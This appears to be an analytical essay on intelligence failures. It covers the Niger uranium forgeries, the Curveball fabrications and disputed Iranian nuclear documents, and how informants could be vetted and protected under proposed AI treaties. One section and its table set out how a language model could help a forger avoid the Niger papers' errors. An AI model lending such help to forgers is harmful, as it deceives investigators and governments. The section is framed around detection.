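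The agency checked its first impression by questioning Iraqi officials, speaking to officials in Niger and consulting outside experts, who agreed with its conclusion. On 3 March it told the US mission in Vienna that the papers were forgeries, and four days later ElBaradei told the Security Council. The CIA wrote in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), dated 11 March, that it did not dispute the finding. It later concluded that its three original reports were based on the forgeries. In April it withdrew two of them and reissued the third with a warning that the information might be fabricated.

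The IAEA concluded in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that the allegations based on these documents were unfounded, but that this did not show that Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

### The British claim

The British government's dossier of 24 September 2002 stated that Iraq had "sought" significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In July 2003 the prime minister, Tony Blair, said this claim came from separate intelligence, not from the forged papers. In 2004 an official inquiry under Lord Butler accepted the government's position and called the claim "well-founded".

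According to Cirincione, the separate intelligence seems to have concerned the 1999 visit. British agencies reasoned that uranium could have been discussed during the visit because it made up three quarters of Niger's exports, Iraq had bought it there before, and other evidence suggested Iraq wanted to restart its nuclear programme. The Butler review mentioned further evidence from 2002, but according to Cirincione it also described the intelligence on uranium as inconclusive.

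A little independent evidence supports this. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger, where he met Ibrahim Mayaki, who had been prime minister in 1999. Mayaki knew of no sale, but said that a businessman had urged him in 1999 to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations". Mayaki took this to mean uranium and let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. Wilson thought a sale was highly doubtful.

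Critics reply that Iraq did not need more yellowcake because it already had over 500 tons of natural uranium, although this was under IAEA seal. They also argue that the consortium would have noticed a diversion. That objection is strong against the claim that Niger sold uranium, but weaker against the British claim, since Iraq could have asked for uranium it had little chance of getting. More seriously, Britain has never published the intelligence behind its claim. The Arms Control Association doubts that this intelligence would prove the claim, and the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, found no evidence that the country had tried to buy uranium abroad.

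The French had also believed that their information was sound. Outsiders cannot check whether the British material was independent of the forgeries without seeing it. The public evidence suggests that Iraq may have been interested in Niger's uranium in 1999, which is much less than Bush's audience would have understood from the word "learned".

### Who forged the papers

In 2005 the WMD Commission reported that it was still unclear who had forged the papers and why, and that the FBI was investigating. An IAEA official told Prospect that someone had obtained old letterheads and signatures and then "cut and pasted". Many of the clues point to Rome. Burba's source was an Italian man, some of the letters were addressed to Niger's ambassador there, and the stamps were supposedly from his embassy.

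The Lawrence Journal-World's *Fake document tied to Niger Embassy* reports that a source close to the investigation suspected someone in Niger's embassy of wanting quick money. The price Burba's source asked is consistent with this, and a forger who only needed to convince a buyer might well have been careless. But the seller may not have been the forger, and someone with a political aim could have used a paid intermediary. Prospect raised the possibility that British intelligence was involved, because former officials said it had spread false stories about Iraq in the 1990s, but none of them could say that it had made these papers. The poor workmanship is some evidence against a professional intelligence service, as a senior IAEA official argued.

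### The same forgery with a language model

A forger with a current language model could avoid many of these errors. The model could write fluent official French, check dates against a calendar, and search the web for the right minister and constitution. It could check the whole set for contradictions, such as a letter marked as received before it was written. A model would help less with the errors that came from a lack of genuine material.

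| Error in the Niger papers | What exposes it | Would a forger with a current model still make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, wrong weekday | A careful reader and a calendar | Rarely |
| Former minister, old constitution | Public reference works | Rarely, if the model can search the web |
| Impossible order of dates | Comparing the papers with one another | Less often |
| Wrong names for junior officials | Internal staff lists | Often |
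| Outdated letterhead, odd stamps | Genuine letters from the same office and month | Often, unless the forger has recent originals |
| Poor presidential signature | Authentic signatures | Less often, since samples are easy to find |
| Absurd "Global Support" alliance | Knowledge of the countries' relations | Only if the forger ignored the model's advice |

Public sources are much less useful for exposing a forgery now than they were in 2003, because the forger can consult them first. Comparing a document with real correspondence, as the IAEA did, would still work if the examiners had letters the forger had never seen. They could also look up a letter's reference number in the ministry's register and ask whether the office that supposedly received it had a copy. But Niger would have had a motive to hide a real sale, so its denial or a missing register entry would be weak evidence. The mining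 consortium's production and delivery records would be more convincing, since a forger in Rome could not alter them.

Investigators can also look for the uranium itself. In November 2002 the US Navy reported that uranium from Niger was waiting in a warehouse in Benin for shipment to Iraq. An American officer visited in December and saw only what looked like bales of cotton. The officer had no radiation detector and could not rule out that something was behind them.

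Laboratory tests on ink and paper would have been of little use, because the Americans and the IAEA had only copies. If the documents had been well forged, the IAEA's work could have taken weeks instead of a few hours, because the agency would have had to check records in Niger and France. The invasion might have begun before the agency finished.

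## Curveball and the vetting of human sources

The uranium papers were a minor part of the American case against Iraq. A more important charge, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, came almost entirely from one asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. American intelligence agencies had several chances to discover this before the war, but the CIA did not question him until a year after the invasion.

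### What he told German intelligence

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi reached Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. According to Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, this led to interviews with Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. He said he was a chemical engineer and that his office in Iraq had begun a secret programme in 1995 to make biological agents in mobile units, out of reach of UN inspectors. One unit had supposedly started production in 1997. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident at a production site killed 12 workers.

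The BND would not let the Americans question him, saying he would refuse to speak to them. It passed its findings to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose human intelligence branch issued almost 100 reports based on his statements between January 2000 and September 2001. Al-Janabi had spoken in English and Arabic, which the Germans translated into German and the DIA then translated into English. The BND also refused to give the CIA transcripts of the interviews.

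The DIA branch did not try to check his story. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that the branch was only a "conduit", and that a source counted as validated if analysts believed the information. Analysts reading reports in Washington could judge whether the story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether the man had ever held the job he described.

### From one source to "high confidence"

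In the late 1990s, American intelligence agencies thought that Iraq could have biological weapons. In a December 2000 report based on Curveball's claims, they still cautioned that they could not confirm any production. By October 2001, the CIA's weapons analysts, again relying on him, judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment, the US agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

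The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball supplied about 100 reports, and three other sources supplied one each. One was another asylum seeker, who took back his story in October 2003. Another came from an Iraqi exile group, and the DIA had already called him a fabricator. The estimate described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

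On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that there was an "eye-witness account" of the mobile laboratories and that other sources had corroborated it. Powell and his staff had spent days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from the speech. The WMD Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told Powell of the doubts about Curveball.

### The warnings

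| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Pentagon officer on loan to the CIA met Curveball, who had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none | The officer told CIA colleagues informally, and repeated the concern by email on the eve of Powell's speech |
| Early 2001 | The BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him | The CIA's weapons analysts learned of this, but analysts at other agencies did not |
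| 2001 | Two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took | Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall as a deception |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said | Analysts kept their confidence in his detailed technical descriptions |
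| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND had been unable to verify his information | Powell used it nine days later |

The hangover was weak evidence against Curveball, because an honest defector might also drink. The wall was much stronger, since it contradicted something he claimed to have seen. Analysts could dismiss it because they already believed Iraq was hiding its weapons. A CIA memorandum even argued that years of "fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden the laboratories. But the searches would also have been fruitless if there were no laboratories. Analysts who count both finding and not finding the laboratories as support for the charge cannot discover that it is false.

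### Who knew

CIA officials still disagree about how far the doubts spread. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European division, said that the BND's representative in Washington told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and warned that the BND would deny saying so. Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the representative denied saying this and remembered saying only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. If Drumheller's account is right, he had been told to expect this denial, so it does little to settle the matter.

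On 19 December an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting about Curveball. Margaret Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted him, that his information had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had grown less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. The agency's leading analyst on Iraqi biological weapons replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. Henoch answered that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described. The aide, who regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, wrote a summary that played down Henoch's doubts.

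Drumheller said he warned McLaughlin in person shortly before Powell's speech, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, and his calendar did not show one, but Henoch and the head of the CIA's operations branch both recalled Drumheller telling them about it. Drumheller also said he mentioned problems with the German reporting to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, but Tenet remembered only asking for a phone number. Tenet complained that a letter from the head of the BND, again refusing access to Curveball, had gone to Drumheller in December and never reached the director's office.

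The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard them in full. It noticed that the criticism grew milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. In an email before the December meeting, for example, Henoch wrote that Curveball had "some access to some of this information" and had been "embellishing, a bit". A manager who read this would have expected exaggeration, not a wholly invented programme. In a statement that Prados reproduces, McLaughlin fairly asked why officers with serious doubts had passed up so many chances to press them. One reason is that Drumheller did not realise until January 2003 how much of the case depended on Curveball.

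### How the story collapsed

In April and May 2003 coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq, and the CIA and DIA published a paper presenting them as mobile weapons plants. Curveball identified components in photographs that were similar to those he had described. This was a poor test because he knew which answer would help him. A better test would have been to ask him to pick the real trailer from pictures of several similar ones. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen.

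Investigators in Iraq then did the checks that nobody had done in Germany. The supposed designers of the laboratories did not know who Curveball was. His supervisors said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the programme began. Travel records showed he had been abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency formally withdrew his reports in May, about seven months after its analysts in Iraq concluded that they were "all false".

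Al-Janabi admitted the lie in an interview with the *Guardian*, which Common Dreams (2011) reprinted. CBS News, in *Iraqi: I'm Proud My WMD Lies Led To War In Iraq*, quoted him as saying that he had seized a chance "to fabricate something to topple the regime". The following year he told the BBC that he had made up all the crucial evidence, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). The CIA had suspected that he lied to get permanent asylum. That explanation fits better with his declining cooperation after he got residence, and toppling a dictator is a more flattering reason for lying. Because he is a known liar, the travel records are better evidence than his confession.

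He also told the *Guardian* that the BND had once confronted him with a denial from his former boss. DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report* says that he retracted his story but that the BND continued to take him seriously.

### A fabricator whose report stayed in use

Washington representatives of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, introduced one of the supporting sources to the DIA. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. Soon after the DIA first interviewed him in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service judged that he was making things up. In May the DIA issued a fabrication notice, a warning to other agencies that a source has invented information.

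But the DIA did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. An analyst who came across the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report's unnamed source was the man the notice was about. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the information came from this source.

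The CIA's later investigations found no evidence that the exile group had coached Curveball, and concluded that the group's sources had little effect on the overall assessments. The main harm in this case was that one fabricator seemed to confirm another. The DIA now reissues a fabricator's reports with a warning attached. In 2005, though, American agencies still had no electronic system for tracing which finished papers relied on a given source.

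### The defector who was right

Refusing to believe defectors would also have been a mistake. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Earlier that year, UN inspectors had confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. After Kamel left, Iraq admitted making about 30,000 litres of biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, and arming 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. American agencies had greatly underestimated this programme. Kamel also revealed new details about Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX, and in 1998 American tests found traces of degraded VX on fragments of an Iraqi warhead.

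In an interview with UN inspectors that August, Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Saddam had ordered Kamel himself to destroy the biological stocks in 1991, and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Yet the October 2002 estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons.

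The analysts had some reason for caution, since Iraq had lied for years and Kamel had helped to run the programmes it hid. They had also learned from his revelations how badly they could underestimate Iraq, which made them readier to believe Curveball. But the part of Kamel's testimony that they discounted was true. A vetting system should therefore test claims that clear an accused state as carefully as claims that incriminate it. It also has to work quickly, because a source may not remain available. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed within days.

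### How to test an informant

Investigators should first establish who the informant is and whether that person could have seen what they describe. Unlike Kamel's position, Curveball's was not public knowledge. The records that exposed him were in Iraq, but the BND could ask his former boss. The WMD Commission wrote that collectors should check a source's access even when another government controls the source, as the CIA's operations branch routinely tries to do.

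Almost every defector wants something, including the honest ones, so a motive to lie is weak evidence of lying. Comparing what informants say before and after they get what they want is more useful. Investigators also have to consider whether a government or an exile group is directing the source.

Detail supports a source's account only if an outsider could not have supplied it, however persuasive it sounds. American contractors confirmed that Curveball's design for a mobile laboratory would work, but someone with engineering training could have produced a workable design for a laboratory that did not exist. Suppose a genuine insider has a 0.9 chance of giving a workable design and a trained liar has a 0.6 chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a workable design raises the odds that the source is telling the truth by only half. Much of what the agencies corroborated had appeared in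 open literature or concerned places that may not have been restricted. An unpublished fact about the inside of a building would have been better evidence.

An informant who says that trailers drive through a particular gate is predicting what satellite images will show there. Investigators should write down in advance which observations would count against an informant's story. Otherwise they can explain away a failed prediction, as the CIA's analysts did with the wall.

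Several people should question the informant on different days, without knowing what the others heard. They should keep transcripts in the original language and avoid supplying details that the informant can repeat. Pressing for more material can produce fabrication, as it did with captured American airmen in Korea. Small contradictions are normal when honest people recall events, and a well-rehearsed liar may be perfectly consistent, so investigators should give most weight to large contradictions about things the informant claims to have seen.

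When another source seems to confirm a claim, investigators need to know where that source got the information. Two defectors may have heard the same rumour or had the same sponsor, just as the French and Italian reports on Niger relied on the same set of forgeries. The number of reports is also a poor guide to reliability, since 100 reports came from Curveball alone.

If a source turns out to be a fabricator, the agency that issued the source's reports should withdraw all of them. It should then tell everyone who used them, including analysts whose later assessments cite them only indirectly.

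### Would a polygraph have helped?

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the US National Research Council found that tests about a specific event distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but far from perfect. Most of the studies it reviewed took place in laboratories, where the subjects had much less to lose than a real defector.

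The committee also worked through an example of screening 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people. That is 80% of the spies and 16% of the innocent, a likelihood ratio of 5. If investigators thought an informant was as likely to be lying as not, and the same error rates applied, failing the test would raise the probability of lying to 83% and passing it would lower it to 19%.

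Investigators could use a result like that to decide where to ask more questions, but it is too weak to justify accepting or rejecting an important source. Error rates could also be higher in practice, because a frightened but truthful person may react strongly and a liar may have practised. Curveball's travel records were far more informative than any plausible polygraph result.

### Protecting informants under an AI agreement

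Researchers who design international limits on AI development also want to use informants, since satellites and inspectors could miss work inside a secret laboratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that large AI projects involve hundreds of people who might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, listed 287 contributors. But a government could confine a violation to a small, loyal group, and automation may reduce the number of people needed.

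Informants have good reason to be afraid. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that organisations retaliated against between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in their sample, and that four of the 30 received death threats. These figures may not be typical, because they drew the cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. They studied how to attract tips and deliberately left out how to process them, so their data cannot show how often informants lie.

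Baker and colleagues' main safeguard is to have the government under inspection regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifying side controls, where each could talk privately. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation would not give an informant away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes interviews in neutral places and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance.

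The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies more on legal protection. Its Article X would forbid retaliation against informants and their relatives, and would cancel any contract that stops them from reporting. Member states would offer them asylum and safe passage. Informants could report anonymously to the treaty's technical body, which would protect their identities.

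Another clause could undermine that protection by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the body would have to give the report to the Chinese government. Even if the report omitted the engineer's name, its details might identify them, because few people would know about the project. The rule would need an exemption for any information that could identify an informant.

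### Catching a false informant

Baker and colleagues suggest several checks that would have helped with Curveball. Inspectors could compare employees' claimed roles with their publications and social media, and ask questions that someone in that job should be able to answer. These checks are meant to catch a government that sends impostors to meet inspectors, but they would also work on an informant. Employees could also compare their employer's declarations with what they know, giving inspectors specific discrepancies to investigate. Repeated visits would let different people question the same informant.

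Anonymous reports are much harder to vet, because investigators cannot check whether an unidentified source had access to the information. Someone posing as a whistleblower at a food-delivery company has already used AI-generated documents to support an invented story. A workable compromise is to let a few staff of the verification body know the informant's name and have them keep it from every government.

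Rewards can also give informants a reason to lie. Baker and colleagues would pay informants only if someone could independently confirm their allegations, which would discourage people from inventing charges for money. But Curveball's reward was the right to stay in Germany, and he received it while his story was still unverified. The draft treaty offers asylum to people who provide "credible information" in "good faith", and a skilled liar could appear to meet both conditions. Yet withholding asylum until their claims are confirmed could get honest informants killed. It would be safer to grant asylum based on the danger a person faces and to make clear that further accusations will not improve their chances.

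Article X does not specify how to decide whether information is credible. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, can request more information or, by consensus, approve an inspection. The inspected country must then open the site within 24 hours. This deadline would make an inspection a good test of an informant's report of an undeclared data centre, since thousands of chips are hard to move in a day. But the consensus rule would let either government block an inspection of its own sites, leaving a true report unconfirmed. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by excluding both the requesting and the inspected country from the decision.

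Inspections would be less useful for checking a report that a few researchers were secretly improving training methods, because the researchers might need only ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation that could include more interviews. This gives investigators time to vet the informant before governments impose penalties. But the request could reveal the informant's identity, so investigators should first remove details that only a few people knew.

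The whistleblower provisions in both proposals lack a procedure for withdrawing a false report. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each receive a copy of each report and use it in their own intelligence assessments. If a report later proved to be fabricated, the technical body would have to notify both governments and ask them to correct every assessment that had used it.

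## The disputed documents on Iran's nuclear work

From 2005 the IAEA investigated Iran's past nuclear work, relying partly on documents that Iran called forgeries. The agency had exposed the Niger papers within hours, but it found no such decisive evidence against the Iranian documents, and it never publicly declared them authentic. It called the information credible, mainly because different sources agreed, but critics have questioned how independent those sources were.

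### The "alleged studies"

American officials presented the documents to the IAEA's leaders in Vienna in July 2005. The agency called them the "alleged studies" documentation, and journalists often called them the laptop documents. They consisted of over a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings, along with videos.

The annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes three lines of work, mostly from 2002 and 2003. The first was a process for making "green salt", a uranium compound that Iran could have prepared for enrichment or turned into metal. The second was the development of fast detonators that fire almost simultaneously, which an implosion bomb requires. The third, Project 111, examined how to fit a spherical payload into the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile and went through at least 14 designs.

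If the documents were genuine, there was little doubt about what they meant. The agency and experts from countries that had not supplied the information compared the missile payload with non-nuclear alternatives, such as chemical weapons, and ruled them out. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme.

In a 117-page reply that month, Iran confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". It objected that the files were electronic, so anyone could have altered them. Iranian officials also pointed out that the missile studies had no security markings or official stamps, and that the green-salt diagrams contained technical mistakes. The officials had to find these faults without being allowed to keep the documents, which put them at a disadvantage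 if Iran was innocent.

### How the IAEA weighed them

The agency considered the collection too large and too complex to be a likely forgery. The reports of six engineering groups were consistent with one another, and the letters resembled the everyday correspondence of a real project. These features are reasonable evidence against a crude forgery like the Niger papers. They are weaker evidence against a forgery by an intelligence service with engineers and a large budget, particularly one that could mix invented documents with genuine Iranian ones. Language models have since made it much easier to produce a large volume of text.

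More than ten other states supplied information that tended to support the documents, including financial records and details of purchases and travel. As with the French and Italian reports on Niger, this agreement is much weaker evidence if the states shared a source. Suppose each of ten reports is three times as likely to exist if Iran had a weapons programme. Their combined likelihood ratio would be about 59,000 if they were independent, but only 3 if they all repeated one original. The agency questioned the state that had supplied the documents about its forensic tests and underlying sources, but did not explain in the annex how it had ruled out a common origin for the other reports.

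The agency also compared the documents with what it had learned independently. In 2008 Iran told inspectors that it had developed fast detonators, though for civil and conventional military uses. Two Iranian researchers had presented a paper on them at a conference in 2005. The CIA already had the documents by November 2004, according to Karsten Voigt, a former German foreign ministry official cited by the Institute for Public Accuracy. A forger would therefore have needed to know about the detonator work before the researchers presented it, so that work corroborates the documents better than a list of well-known names would.

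The agency verified through three separate routes that a foreign weapons expert had worked in Iran from about 1996. Iran later confirmed this but said he was there to help make tiny industrial diamonds, which left only the purpose of his work in dispute.

In 2015, as part of the diplomacy around the nuclear deal, Iran allowed the agency to visit two workshops that, according to the documents, had made parts for Project 111. Inspectors found that the workshops' features and equipment matched the documents' descriptions. A forger could have described real workshops, so the visits gave the documents only modest support.

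The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) also contains findings that weakened the case. The agency judged the green-salt process "technically flawed" and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. It considered one indicator of work on neutron sources, which start a bomb's chain reaction, weaker than it had previously thought. It concluded overall that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003 and continued some activities afterwards, but that the work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

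### The case for forgery

Some of the doubts came from inside the IAEA. In 2008 David Albright, a former IAEA consultant who runs a research institute in Washington, said that the office of the agency's director general, ElBaradei, considered the documents forgeries. The investigative historian Gareth Porter, who reported that remark, made the most detailed public case against the documents' authenticity.

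Porter's best argument is about the shape of the missile's nose. The drawings showed the plain cone of the original Shahab-3, but in August 2004 Iran tested a missile with a new nose shaped like a baby's bottle. Missile specialist Michael Elleman estimated that Iran had introduced the main changes two to five years before that test. Porter reasons that Iranian engineers would have used the new shape, but foreign forgers could not have known about it until the test.

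Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation until 2010, replied that the group had worked separately from the missile programme. Porter objects that the collection included a letter asking a missile manufacturer for data. The letter undermines Heinonen's explanation, but early studies could have used the missile Iran already had, because the new one had not yet flown. The old shape makes forgery more likely but does not prove it.

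Another argument that the documents were forged concerns a project number. In the documents, "Project 5/15" was an ore-processing project within the secret weapons programme. Iran later produced records, which the IAEA accepted, showing that its civilian atomic energy organisation had started a uranium ore plant under that code in August 1999, more than two years before the supposed weapons programme began. Porter concludes that the forgers borrowed a code they had heard of. But a military programme could have taken over a civilian project and kept its number. A forger would also have needed to know an internal Iranian code, so the match may even be evidence that the documents are authentic.

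Porter also questions a letter that an engineering company sent in May 2003 to Kimia Maadan, the firm named on a green-salt diagram. Iran confirmed that the letter was real and supplied its own copy. The copy from the Americans had handwritten notes about the missile project, but Iran's did not. Someone could have added the notes to a genuine letter to link an ordinary purchase to a warhead, or an employee could have written on one copy and not the other. Handwriting experts might have made progress with the original page, but they have much less to examine in an electronic copy.

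A senior IAEA official told Porter that the missing stamps were not a "killer argument", because intelligence services remove markings that might reveal which copy leaked. Porter replies that the agency could have asked to see the originals. When he asked Heinonen whether it had, Heinonen said, "I don't want to answer that question." Porter concludes that nobody checked, but Heinonen's refusal to answer doesn't establish that. The official's explanation shows that, to protect its source, a supplier must remove some of the evidence an examiner needs.

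Accounts of the documents' origin also changed. Officials first told journalists that the documents came from a stolen laptop. In a later version, the wife of a German intelligence source smuggled them out of Iran after the authorities discovered him in 2003, but some were dated January and February 2004. In 2013 Voigt told Porter that German intelligence had described the source as an untrustworthy member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an armed Iranian opposition group. Because Israel had allegedly used this group to pass on information before, Porter concludes that Israel forged the documents. His evidence is circumstantial, mainly that Israel had a motive and a suitable channel, and the source's unreliability does not prove that the documents were forged.

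Albright initially shared some of these doubts. In his reply to Porter, *In Response to Gareth Porter's Ridiculous Attack*, he wrote that evidence from several countries, including evidence that the documents were not forged, had since persuaded him that the allegations were credible. He did not describe that evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was independent. Porter identified real anomalies but went too far in concluding that the documents "cannot possibly be authentic".

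The evidence of a weapons programme went beyond the documents. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted such a programme in 2003. They had reportedly intercepted conversations in which a senior officer complained about the decision to halt it. Porter suggests that the officer may have been complaining about the end of a policy debate instead.

### The diagram with the wrong units

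On 27 November 2012 the Associated Press (2012) published a diagram leaked by officials from "a country critical of Iran's atomic program". The diagram supposedly came from Iranian computer simulations of a 50-kiloton nuclear explosion, more than three times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A diplomat told the AP that it was one of the diagrams the IAEA's 2011 report drew on.

Within days, two physicists, Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012), found a "massive error" in the graph. One curve showed the explosion's power over time, and the area under such a curve is the total energy released. If the axis was in kilotons per second, as labelled, the explosion would have released nearly 2 million kilotons, more than 30 times the energy of the largest bomb ever tested.

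Albright pointed out that the curve would give about 50 kilotons if it were labeled in joules per 10 nanoseconds instead of kilotons per second. One kiloton is about 4.18 trillion joules, so one kiloton per second is about 42,000 joules per 10 nanoseconds. Changing the label therefore divides the energy by about 42,000, from 2 million kilotons to about 48. This suggests that the mistake was probably in the label, not in the calculation behind the curve.

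Butt and Dalnoki-Veress had called the diagram "either slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax". An error cannot show which it was, because a careless Iranian scientist and a careless forger could both mislabel an axis. If they were equally likely to do so, the error favors neither explanation. The physicists acknowledged in WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction* that no technical analysis of the diagram could establish its origin. They also noted that the power peaked after about 130 nanoseconds, whereas in a realistic explosion it peaks within 40. Relabeling the axis would not fix this second error, which makes the diagram poor physics but does not identify who drew it.

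According to the Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, a diplomat said the IAEA had noticed the flaw soon after receiving the diagram. The agency suspected that an Iranian scientist, Majid Shahriari, had simplified it for government officials. It also had a spreadsheet, supposedly his, whose data gave the correct yield. Shahriari had been assassinated in 2010, so he could not confirm any of this. Butt and Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineering professor, told Inter Press Service that if the spreadsheet held only the points plotted on the diagram, it was no evidence that the diagram was genuine, since a forger could have made both.

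The IAEA later found that some of the modelling material supplied by member states shared wording and numerical values with published Iranian papers. The same scientists could have written both, or a forger could have copied from the published papers. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive but called the calculations "incomplete and fragmented".

### The archive Israel removed

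In early 2018 Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel believed this was around a fifth of an archive on Iran's past weapons work. Netanyahu announced the operation that April, and Israel gave complete copies of the material to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France.

*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes a briefing that a group of Harvard experts received in Israel in January 2019. They saw copies and a few original documents, all chosen by Israeli officials, and could not tell whether the rest of the archive contained evidence in Iran's favour. None of them was an authentication expert or read Farsi. They still thought that the scope and detail of the material, and its consistency with public records, made "a convincing case that the archive is real".

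The archive suggested that Iran's programme was far more advanced than the IAEA had described in 2015. Iran had apparently approved and budgeted for five weapons of 10 kilotons each and an underground test. By 2003 it had finished a weapon design and was preparing to make the parts, though it had almost none of the enriched uranium it needed. Photographs showed an explosives chamber at the Parchin military complex, and other files indicated that more than a dozen foreign experts had helped. Arnold and colleagues concluded that the IAEA had misjudged Iran's progress, but they relied partly on Israeli officials' interpretation of the files.

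Iran denied that the archive was authentic and called it "laughably absurd" that it would leave sensitive files in "some random warehouse". That objection is weak, since an inconspicuous building can be a good hiding place. A better reason for caution is that if Israel had produced the earlier documents, as Porter believes, it could also have made the archive match them. Agreement between the two collections is therefore less persuasive than evidence from places where inspectors could look for themselves.

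### What samples added

Inspectors had already tried this at Parchin. The agency asked to visit a building there in February 2012, but Iran did not allow it until September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images showed work on the building's walls and roof, demolitions nearby and soil being scraped away. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. Samples the agency kept in its custody contained no trace of explosives or their ingredients, which contradicted that account. But inspectors found no chamber, and the agency judged two particles of processed uranium too few to indicate nuclear work.

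Later samples were more incriminating. In September 2018 Netanyahu publicly said that a second warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, stored nuclear equipment. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors found processed uranium particles there in 2019, and at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan, in 2020. Iran had cleared the ground at a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, years earlier.

In May 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency concluded that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It linked the sites to a secret, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Its conclusions rest on very different kinds of evidence:

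| Finding | Documents, images and other information | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Missile payload studies | Alleged studies documents; two workshops matched their descriptions | None |
| Computer modelling of a bomb | Material from member states; similarities with Iranian publications | None |
| Explosives chamber at Parchin | Information from member states and satellite images | Contradicted Iran's account of the building but did not show a chamber |
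| Neutron-source work at Lavisan-Shian | Information that Iran disputes | Little to sample after Iran cleared the site |
| Pilot uranium plant at Varamin | Documents that Iran calls fabricated | Showed uranium, but not what Iran had used the site for |
| Uranium at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan | Information that prompted the visits | Processed uranium at all three |

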